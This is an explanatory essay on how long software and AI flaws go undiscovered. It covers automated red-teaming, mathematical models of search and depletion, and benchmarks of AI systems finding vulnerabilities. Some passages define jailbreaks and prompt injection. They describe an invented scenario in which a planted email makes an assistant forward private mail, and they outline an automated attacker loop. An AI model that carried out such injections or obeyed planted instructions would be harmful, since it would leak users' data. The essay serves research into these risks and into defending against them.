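# Automated red-teaming by AI and the time it takes to discover flaws

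## What a discovery lag is and how automated red-teaming works

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its flaws. Security teams have long done this to computer networks, and AI companies now do it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Testers have turned to automation because manual red-teaming is slow, expensive and hard to scale, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026). An automated attacker is an AI system that proposes attacks, tries them, and revises them based on the results.

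Language models also search ordinary software for security flaws, largely by reading its source code. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published up to November 2026, concludes that AI agents have discovered, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

Both kinds of search are relevant to an old problem. Flaws often go unnoticed in working systems for years. The discovery lag is the time from when a flaw, or the design feature that makes it possible, comes into use until someone finds the flaw.

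### The dates in a flaw's life

Take an invented example: a small open-source library that opens image files, with one mistake in it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2015 | A programmer adds code with a faulty length check |
| 1 June 2015 | The version with the faulty code goes out to users |
| 1 June 2024 | A researcher finds the flaw and tells the maintainers |
| 1 August 2024 | The maintainers release a corrected version |
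| 1 September 2024 | The maintainers disclose the flaw to the public |
| 1 October 2024 | Attackers first exploit it, against people who have not updated |
| 1 March 2026 | The last affected machine gets the corrected version |

The discovery lag is the nine years from June 2015 to June 2024. The two months of repair and the nineteen months of slow updating are separate delays, and a better search for flaws might not shorten either.

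The nine-year discovery lag starts in June rather than March, following *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which counts a flaw as existing only once there is some chance that people have deployed the software. Published measurements often use other start and end points. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measures from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it, which gives nine years and five months here. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, measures the period in which attackers could use a flaw, from release until users install the patch, which gives ten years and nine months. Of these three "lifetimes" for the same flaw, only the nine-year figure is a discovery lag. The difference matters less when discovering a flaw takes much longer than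 fixing it, as in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), in which the code-hosting company GitHub put the two at 218 weeks and 4.4 weeks.

The date of discovery is the least certain entry in the table because, as Arbaugh and colleagues point out, the first person to find a flaw may never tell anyone. If a criminal had found the image flaw in 2019 and kept quiet, the true lag would be about four years, but the recorded lag would still be nine.

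A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or exploits it. The image flaw was a zero-day until August 2024. Anthropic, the AI company, uses the word for flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, and the two definitions usually cover the same flaws. A CVE record is an entry in the common public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each record has an identifier for one specific vulnerability, so people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

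Real cases are often less orderly than the table. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, examined 94 vulnerabilities that took at least a year to get from their first trace on GitHub to public disclosure. In six of them, the fix came only after disclosure. In another six, the developers had fixed the flaw before anyone reported it, which suggests silent repairs. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, separates a fix that is ready from a fix that users have in its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, because a company that runs its software as an online service can take both steps at once. Most chatbots are online services, so their owners can change the model for every user in a day, leaving few machines without the update.

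### Where the clock starts for an AI system

Programmers can usually trace a software flaw to a particular change in the code, but when the flaw began may still be debatable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the AI model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. The paper gives the flaw's age as 16 years, though counting from the original mistake would make it 23.

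A language model has no such line of code. Its behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody can point to the edit that made a given trick work. Most of these tricks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developers meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. Jailbreaks typically come from the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules, while prompt injections typically come from an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. The terms are not settled, however. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection in a 2024 taxonomy, and Willison calls this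 a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on that document.

An outsider can carry out prompt injection only if a product is designed to let its model read text that the user didn't type. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a report on an automated attacker of that name, lists browsers, connected apps and local files among the channels that give attackers this opportunity. It therefore makes sense to measure the discovery lag for prompt injection from when a product with such a channel comes into use.

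Suppose a company launches an email assistant in January 2023, replaces its model in October 2024, and learns in January 2025 that a sentence planted in an incoming message can make the assistant forward private mail. The discovery lag is two years if counted from the launch of the assistant, which made the attack possible, but three months if counted from the release of the current model. The two-year figure better measures how long the design left an opening, but it may overstate the age of this particular flaw, since the 2023 model might not have followed the planted sentence. Only a test on the old model could settle that, and the old model may no longer be available. Discovery lags for AI systems have this extra uncertainty, and so does any comparison of them with lags for software.

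### Instances and classes

A failure class is a kind of flaw, and each occurrence of the flaw is an instance of that class. One well-known class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control. Arbaugh and colleagues report that in March 1997 a security researcher disclosed a buffer overflow in the login step of a mail server from the University of Washington. Another buffer overflow, in a different part of the server's authentication code, came to light only in July 1998, even though everyone in the field already knew about the class.

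Finding a new class of flaw differs from finding a single instance because it gives people something to look for in every other system. The class has its own lag, which runs from the first use of systems vulnerable to it until someone recognises the pattern. After that, individual instances still have lags, as with the mail server.

Security catalogues use separate schemes for individual vulnerabilities, which get CVE identifiers, and for the types of error behind them, which are labelled under the Common Weakness Enumeration. But one CVE entry can cover several flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a single entry for the Bluetooth drivers in Linux that covers missing checks in several manufacturers' code, which five separate changes had introduced over eight years. The type labels also form a hierarchy, with "incorrect calculation" above "divide by zero", so whether a find belongs to a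 new class depends on how finely one sorts. The same difficulty arises with AI. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT‑Red with discovering a "novel class" of prompt injection attacks, but under a coarser scheme the discovery is another way of doing prompt injection.

### The flaws nobody has found

Nobody can measure the lag of an undiscovered flaw, and this distorts every average. If ten flaws ship on the same day and testers find four after one year, three after three years and three after twelve, the average lag is 4.9 years. Someone who calculates the average in year five gets only 1.9 years, because the last three flaws haven't been found yet.

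Researchers can measure only age at discovery, which is how old a flaw is when someone finds it, so their data leave out flaws that nobody has found. This age does not necessarily rise and fall with the lag. In year twelve of the example, the new finds are twelve years old on average, even though the searchers have just cleared the backlog.

Averages from real data also depend on the sample. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 bugs from the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using notes in which developers name the change that caused each bug. The average time to a fix was 2.8 years among fixes from 2025 and 2.1 years across the full history since 2005. Qu also warns that the data are "right-censored", meaning that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, so recent years may look better than they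 turn out to be.

That warning is sound, but the problem is arguably worse than censoring. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) distinguishes censoring, where the observer has part of the information about a duration, from truncation, where the observer has none. A living policyholder is a censored case, because the insurer knows who the person is, when the policy began, and that the person has lived at least this long. An undiscovered flaw has no record at all, so analysts do not know how many 2022 bugs remain to be found.

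### The search loop

Automated searches for flaws in AI models and in software use the same loop. Given a goal, a proposer suggests an attempt to try on the target, a success check determines whether the attempt exposed a real flaw, and a revision step uses the result to shape the next attempt. The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

Automated searching for flaws is older than language models. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to software and watches for crashes. FFmpeg's testers, for instance, have fed it millions of randomly generated video files. A simple fuzzer has no information about what the software is for, so it relies on trying many inputs. A language model can also read the code, or the target's last reply, and guess why an attempt failed before proposing the next one.

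In this loop, an attacking model targets the email assistant from the earlier example. A tester sets the goal, which is to get the assistant to send a private file to an outside address, and lets the attacker control only the body of one incoming email. The attacker writes the email, a copy of the assistant handles it in a simulated mailbox, and a program checks whether the file was sent. If it wasn't, the attacker looks at what the assistant did instead and writes another email. OpenAI built GPT‑Red on this pattern. Each GPT‑Red scenario specifies in advance what the attacker may control and what counts as success. OpenAI also used the loop to train both the attacker and the defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and still completing the original task, so they could not win by refusing to do anything.

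When a model searches code for flaws, each attempt is a hypothesis about the program. Carlini and colleagues put the software and its source code in an environment isolated from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, and ran the program to check whether it was real. It repeated this as needed, then either reported a bug with a demonstration or reported that it had found none. The researchers assigned different copies of the model to different files to avoid collecting the same bug hundreds of times. A fresh copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important, and human experts checked the most severe reports before the software's maintainers saw them.

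These searches differ most in how they check for success. For many software flaws, a tool can confirm success by detecting that the running program accessed memory it should not have. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory flaws partly because they are so easy to verify. A program can also check whether a file left a mailbox. But a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's answer gave real help with something dangerous. In either field, the search detects only what its check covers, so an email assistant that kept the file private but deleted half the inbox would pass the file check.

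Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, which is not a discovery lag. Srivastava and colleagues define the rate as the share of all inputs that produce a failed response. Others count the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker that makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and succeeds once in each, has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

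### Two questions

Whether automated search shortens discovery lags in software and AI depends on whether people find flaws in systems already in use sooner than they otherwise would have. A high success rate in a test cannot show this. Software has decades of dated records to check. AI products that read web pages and email have existed for only a few years, so their lags will look short by comparison, whether people or automated tools do the searching.

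The other question is which failures the search misses, and counting its successes does little to answer it. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by the share of their reported findings that prove correct, because the vulnerabilities a system overlooks in real software are unknown. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many a system catches, or compare its findings with those of human testers working on the same target. Both methods reveal only the missed flaws that somebody else has planted or found.

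## What models of search predict about discovery lags

Researchers use mathematical models to predict how faster search would affect the flaws that remain undiscovered. In the simplest model, searchers find each flaw at a constant yearly rate, however long it has survived, so the expected discovery lag is one divided by that rate. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the expected lag is ten years, and searchers find about 9.5% of new flaws within a year of release.

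### A search that becomes ten times faster

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a large body of software, and searchers find each one at a rate of 0.1 a year. The stock of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000, because at that level searchers find 100 a year (1,000 × 0.1), as many as programmers add. In general, the steady stock equals the yearly inflow multiplied by the expected lag, which is 10 years in this example.

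A new tool then raises the rate from 0.1 to 1, which cuts the expected lag of a new flaw to one year. After t years, the stock has fallen to 100 + 900e^(−t). Searchers find 100 + 900(1 − e^(−1)), or about 669, flaws in the first year.

| Year after the change | Flaws found | Mean age at discovery (years) | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 669 | 9.9 | 431 |
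| 2 | 309 | 8.7 | 222 |
| 3 | 177 | 6.4 | 145 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.4 | 106 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

The mean age of flaws at discovery barely changes in the first year, because most of the flaws found that year predate the tool. By year ten, the number found per year has returned to its earlier level of 100, but new flaws go undiscovered for a tenth as long as they did before the tool.

A more useful number is how many flaws searchers find within a year of release. In this example, it rises from about 10 to 63 for each year's new code, and an analyst can count these flaws without knowing the size of the stock. The comparison is valid only if programmers keep adding flaws at the same pace.

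### A kind of flaw that the tool misses

Now suppose the tool cannot detect ten of the 100 new flaws each year. People still find each of these at the old rate of 0.1 a year, which takes ten years on average. The average lag of a new flaw is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 years instead of one. Making the tool ten times faster again would reduce this only to 1.09 years, and no further speedup would bring it below one year.

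The mix of undiscovered flaws also changes. Before the tool arrived, 100 of the 1,000 undiscovered flaws (10%) were of the hard kind. In the new steady state, 90 ordinary flaws and 100 hard ones remain undiscovered, so the hard kind makes up about 53% of the stock. This change isn't visible in the yearly finds, because the hard kind still accounts for 10% of them. It isn't visible in the initial surge either, which would be 612 finds instead of 669.

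These results assume that people keep looking for flaws the tool misses. If they cut that effort by half because the tool seems to work so well, the hard flaws last 20 years on average and their share of the stock rises to 69%. If they stop, the stock of hard flaws grows by ten a year indefinitely.

### Whether flaws run out

These examples assume a known number of flaws, but the real number is unknown, and the value of searching depends on it. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, defenders can find and fix most of them, and each fix removes a flaw that attackers could have used. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different flaws, so the defenders' fixes will barely slow attackers down. Dan Geer, a security expert quoted by OODA Loop, said that fixing one flaw out of six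 is a real improvement, but fixing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

If developers never extend a program after release, yearly discoveries should fall quickly when it has few, easily found flaws and slowly when it has many that are hard to find. With 1,000 flaws, each found at a rate of 0.1 a year, searchers find 95 in the first year and 39 in the tenth. With 100,000 flaws and a rate of 0.001, they find 100 in the first year and 99 in the tenth. The expected lag is ten years in the first case and a thousand in the second, but the early counts are nearly the same, so only the later decline, which researchers call depletion, distinguishes the two cases.

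In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, to look for a decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla fitted trends to the discoveries in four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and none showed a significant decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline in discoveries.

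When all 1,391 flaws were pooled, the discovery rate declined with a half-life of about 2.5 years. Rescorla considered this the most optimistic reading, because programs released during the study could not yet contain very old flaws, which alone makes discoveries appear to decline with age. In the constant-rate model, a half-life of 2.5 years means an expected lag of 3.6 years. The data were also compatible with no depletion, which would make the expected lag practically infinite. Rescorla therefore concluded that there was no good evidence that finding and disclosing flaws improved software security enough to justify the effort.

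Two years later, Ozment and Schechter revisited the question in *Milk or Wine* with better dates. They traced each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security, to the release that introduced it. Of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 62% were already in the oldest version they examined, from May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow and became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year.

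In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that the number of remaining flaws was decreasing in both. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size as OpenBSD, but Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes on average. A project can add flaws quickly and find them quickly, so a large number of flaws does not imply a long lag.

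A falling count can also mean that people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or with what skill. Neuhaus and Plattner's *Software Security Economics* (2012) found that in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server, the number of vulnerability fixes changed in proportion to the number of people committing them. More people may produce more fixes, or more flaws may bring in more people. Either way, the raw count is a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

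Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, explains that reliability models of this sort need software that hardly changes and a measure of time adjusted for effort. They also assume that the intervals between finds are independent, and a new search technique can break that assumption by exposing a batch of flaws at once. Language models are arguably such a technique, so it is risky to project old trends onto them. Rescorla's argument had a similar limit, since it covered only the routine publication of new instances of known classes of flaw. Rescorla thought that research into new classes and into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

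How often different people find the same flaw also helps to indicate the size of the stock. In the example with 1,000 flaws, somebody else has a 9.5% chance of finding any given one within a year, compared with 0.1% in the example with 100,000. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If those flaws were typical, the expected lag would be about 17 years, which is much closer to the example with 1,000 flaws. But they may not be typical. They could be easier to find than average, since somebody has already found them, or harder, since people who keep flaws secret may prefer ones that seem hard to find.

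Ozment used patch announcements and vulnerability reports to argue that people often rediscover the same flaw within a fairly short time. Schneier cites Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. If searchers work at random, a flaw with an expected lag of two years has about a 0.3% chance of being found again within two days. Heartbleed is only one case and therefore weak evidence, but practitioners recognise the pattern. In the mailing-list thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Thor Lancelot Simon disagreed with Rescorla, saying that in his experience the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study.

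Both sides of this dispute are compatible with some flaws being far easier to find than others. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly distributed. Rescorla suggested that people rediscover the obvious ones while a large number of others hardly shrinks. Either way, searchers could find all the easy flaws without coming close to finding the rest. Lbath and colleagues still call depletion an open question in 2026, though they note that some people expect bugs to run out once AI has searched the existing code.

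### Diminishing returns

If some flaws are harder to find than others, each equal increase in search effort should reveal fewer new flaws than the one before. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this with two popular fuzzers and nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But within a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added about the same number of further flaws, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of further flaws found.

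Böhme and Falk's explanation starts with the probability p that a random input exposes a particular flaw. After n inputs, the chance of having found it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Doubling n nearly doubles that chance while it is small. Summing this chance over all flaws gives the expected number found. When the values of p range from fairly likely to extremely unlikely, each doubling of n makes only a few more flaws likely to be found. Böhme and Falk simulated such a spread and got curves much like the ones they had measured. They note that the exponential cost would disappear if all flaws were equally easy to find.

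This is consistent with a tenfold speed-up cutting lags tenfold. For example, software that will be in use for ten years might have five flaws with expected lags of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. A search ten times faster cuts every lag by 90%, but it raises the number of flaws with an expected lag of ten years or less only from two to three. Another tenfold increase adds just one more. The first speed-up cuts the average lag from 2,222 years to 222, but most users would care more about the two flaws whose expected lags still exceed ten years.

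Böhme and Falk simulated most of these larger fleets by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and dividing the timestamps. This assumes that machines share all their discoveries instantly and without overhead. In a preliminary trial with up to 32 real machines, fuzzers that did not share their discoveries gained much less from the extra hardware. Finding new flaws therefore probably takes more machines than the headline results suggest.

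Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher, raised a more important qualification when he commented on the paper. He pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of its input format can cover more of a program with a fraction of the computing power. A better method changes the probability of finding each bug, so a flaw that one fuzzer has almost no chance of finding may be easy for another to find.

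The same distinction applies to language models. If one model's attempts resemble a fuzzer's random draws, each additional run on the same code should tend to find fewer new flaws. A model that reasons about code differently could cover some of its predecessors' blind spots and find a burst of new flaws in software where few seemed to be left, though its returns might soon diminish too.

### When repair cannot keep up

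Finding flaws faster also creates work for the people who fix them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds a repair queue to the constant-rate model. New flaws join a stock of undiscovered ones, AI multiplies the rate at which searchers find them, and the finds worth acting on join a backlog that maintainers clear at a limited rate. The backlog grows if AI speeds up discovery by more than a critical factor, which equals the yearly repair capacity divided by the yearly number of actionable finds before AI.

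In the earlier example, searchers found 100 flaws a year before the tool arrived. If all of these need fixing and maintainers can repair 150 a year, the critical speed-up is 1.5, far below the tool's tenfold speed-up. Maintainers fall further behind for almost three years, until the backlog reaches about 705 flaws, and they don't clear it until about 18 years after the tool arrives. If they fix flaws in the order reported, a flaw found at the peak waits 4.7 years for repair. New flaws would then spend longer waiting for repair than they spent undiscovered.

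Faghani distinguishes this temporary shock from the permanent flow of new flaws. Once searchers have found the old flaws, they cannot keep finding more than programmers add, however fast the tool is. A repair capacity of 150 flaws a year is therefore enough in the long run, but a capacity of 90 would never be enough.

Developers sometimes remove undiscovered flaws by deleting or rewriting code. If they removed flaws this way at a rate of 0.1 a year, searchers working at the old rate would find only half of all flaws before they disappeared. The faster searchers would find 91%, which would permanently raise yearly reports from 50 to 91. Some of the extra repairs would fix flaws that would have disappeared anyway, although attackers could have used them in the meantime.

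Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which unrepaired flaws help break-ins spread. In a run with search eight times faster and a network built around a few hubs, doubling the repair capacity left a backlog of 0.33 flaws per system and a risk score of 0.66. Weakening the links between systems instead left 0.88 flaws per system and a risk score of 0.83. Faster repair therefore worked better in this run, although the paper's abstract says that weakening links can limit the spread more effectively in such networks. The simulation uses assumed values, so it shows how a backlog could become dangerous but not how likely that is.

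Faster AI may not bring an equal increase in confirmed flaws, either. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate the cost of generating candidate reports from the costs of validating them, demonstrating their impact, and preparing, reviewing and releasing fixes. They treat validation as part of finding a flaw, so the cost per confirmed flaw is the total cost of generation and validation divided by the number of genuine candidates.

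Suppose, using invented prices, that an AI system produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each, people check each one for $200, and one in five is genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs $1,050. If generation becomes ten times cheaper, that cost falls only to $1,005. Discovery speeds up much more where a program can do the checking, as it can for many memory flaws. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time for reviewing and releasing fixes to become the scarce resource, especially in open-source projects.

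### Observations that would separate the models

All of these models allow for a surge of discoveries when AI search is introduced, so a surge is only weak evidence for one model over another. Their predictions differ about what happens after the surge.

| Model | What it assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, limited stock | Every flaw is equally easy to find, at any age | Finds in unchanged code fall by the same percentage each year |
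| Plentiful flaws | Searchers find only a tiny part of the stock | Finds stay high for years, and independent searchers rarely overlap |
| Unequal difficulty | Some flaws are vastly harder to find than others | Finds fall fast and then slowly, and extra computing power adds little |
| A missed kind | The tool cannot detect certain flaws at all | Other methods keep finding old flaws of that kind in code the tool has searched |
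| Limited repair | Maintainers can fix only so many flaws a year | The wait from report to fix grows as reports increase |

The most informative test would be to run a much faster search repeatedly on code that nobody changes. In the example program with 1,000 flaws, a search ten times faster finds 632 flaws in the first year and 233 in the second. With 100,000 flaws, it finds 995 and then 985. Ozment and Schechter needed six years of reports to establish a decline, but a faster search could reveal one much sooner if the researchers also record their effort.

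If a tool stops finding flaws, the program may be nearly free of them, or the tool may have found all the flaws it can. Searching the same code with a different method would help show which is true. The overlap between the two sets of finds also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are common to both, the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. But if both methods tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

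These models fit AI systems less well because researchers built them for software. A developer who replaces a chatbot's underlying model may remove many unknown flaws and introduce others on the same day, so researchers can rarely follow an unchanged system for years. Whether flaws are plentiful also depends on how one counts them. If every wording counts as a separate jailbreak, jailbreaks are almost certainly plentiful, and blocking them one at a time would achieve very little. The underlying weaknesses may be few enough for a search to make real progress.

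## Tests and case reports of AI finding software flaws

Measuring the share of flaws that a search finds requires knowing how many there were. That number was known in two large tests. In one, the organisers planted the flaws, and the other used real flaws that a fuzzer had already found.

### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, in which their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching for flaws and repairing them. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

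*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers set up 63 flaws in code from 24 open-source projects. To ensure that no language model could have read about the flaws in training, they wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. A system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, the system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and could concentrate on what the change affected.

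In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% found and 25% repaired. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws for the final and later corrected the number to 63, so some early accounts imply a lower share.

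DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent about $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on language models. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, but the total works out to roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw found. That total also covered repairs and seven teams duplicating each other's work. Costs have probably fallen a long way since then. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 blog post on reproducing the competition's top results for $600 with generally available models.

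An ordinary fuzzer, without AI, found 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same programs. They gave it 16 processor cores per target and up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw as findable if any of three runs exposed it. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs expected more structured input.

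The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not. Some could be triggered only by a valid file in a complicated format, and others only under a condition that random changes to an input almost never satisfy. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the task had already pointed the system to a recent change.

Given these figures and DARPA's total of 54, every team must have missed two flaws that the fuzzer could find, and neither the fuzzer nor any team found seven others. Zhang and colleagues blame the first kind of miss mainly on engineering problems. For instance, some systems ran out of disk space while building a very large program, and two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final. Two of the seven flaws that nobody found had triggering inputs that involved encryption or bit-level arithmetic, which the models kept getting wrong.

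The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Zhang and colleagues pointed the fuzzer only at entry points that they knew led to a flaw, while the AI systems had to choose among as many as 55 entry points in one project. But nearly all the AI systems had a fuzzer built in, so the 54 finds are not the work of language models alone.

A bigger problem for studying lags is that planted flaws are new, so no earlier search could have found them. Many of the projects use OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and it would probably have already caught many of the 34 easier flaws if they had been real. The flaws left in heavily tested software are the ones such searches missed, so the 86% is a poor guide to how many of them AI would find. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's first count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' later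 one, but the total number of such flaws in the software is unknown.

### A benchmark of known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 projects, all of which OSS-Fuzz had found and developers had fixed. An agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the corrected one. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

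The best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks when it had plenty of time to reason. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting much higher scores of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent can discover flaws, because the description gives it a rough idea of where to look and what is wrong. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. The lower figure probably understates what the agent could find, since it may have found a different flaw in the same program, which would not have counted.

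Different models failed on different tasks. Pooling the results of all the models raised the share of tasks solved from 17.9% to 27.2%. Four agent programs running GPT-4.1 had a pooled score of 18.4%, nearly double the best individual score. So one AI search may find a flaw that another has missed, even if both use the same model.

In the benchmark, the agents also found flaws that nobody had been looking for. They produced 759 inputs that crashed the supposedly corrected versions of programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues confirmed nine new vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. They also found 18 old fixes that had not fully worked.

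Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects supported by OSS-Fuzz, with no description of any flaw, and confirmed another 25 new vulnerabilities. They cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. The agents therefore found at least some flaws that years of fuzzing had missed, though a total of 34 across hundreds of projects is modest.

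A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), omits the description and asks agents to find, prove and repair 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 projects. Agents were good at the repairs, but they had difficulty finding and proving the flaws, which lowered their overall results.

### Better models and longer searches

If newer AI finds more flaws, the models may be better or people may be running them for longer. The difference matters for the time it takes to discover flaws, because longer searches have diminishing returns.

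Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic made the most direct comparison. In early 2026, Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Linux kernel for flaws, then tried to reproduce the results with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. These older models, then six to eight months old, found only a small fraction of the flaws, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026), an article about Carlini's conference talk. Because the code was the same, the result suggests that the difference came from the models, but the article does not give counts or each model's running time.

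In CyberGym's open-ended search, GPT-4.1 found seven new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22 in the same 431 projects. GPT-5 was also set to reason at length, so part of its advantage may come from extra computing. Both models found four of the vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found three that GPT-5 missed.

The number of flaws found rose more in the Firefox browser, but the comparison was less controlled. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 that it fixed in a single release. A commenter on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a news item about Mozilla's announcement, objected that nobody had run the two models under the same conditions. Pesoli and colleagues report that, by the second search, Mozilla had also built a system around its fuzzing equipment to generate test cases, run them in parallel and remove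 duplicates. That system may account for some of the improvement.

Others have argued that the model hardly matters. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers two studies in which small, freely available models reproduced much of the analysis that Anthropic had showcased. In one well-known example, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE spent under $100 using a small model to find a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered. The blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, repeated the exercise on about 50 files with two models that can run on a local machine. At first both seemed to have missed the flaw, but a rerun cast doubt on that result.

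These reruns have a serious weakness because, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, most of the searching is already over once people know which component contains a flaw. A small model that recognises a mistake when given 50 files might never reach it in a codebase of many thousands. A fairer comparison would give each model the whole codebase and the same budget, and measure how long it takes to find anything useful. Until somebody publishes one, Carlini's rerun and the CyberGym search are the better evidence, and both favour the newer model.

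### Three sets of old flaws

Carlini's search also uncovered the oldest of the well-known Linux flaws found by AI, in the part of the kernel that lets computers share files over a network. The code set aside 112 bytes to store a reply, but a reply refusing to lock a file could take up to 1,056 bytes. The excess would overwrite other memory, and an attacker could control some of what was written.

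The article dates the flaw to March 2003, but the change it quotes is from 22 September of that year. In a note on the change, the programmer wrote that 112 bytes was enough for every operation the code then handled, and that file locking would be added "soon". The flaw may therefore have begun slightly later, if the buffer became too small only when locking was added. The FFmpeg mistake similarly became a vulnerability only after other code changed. Either way, the flaw was about 22 years old when it was discovered.

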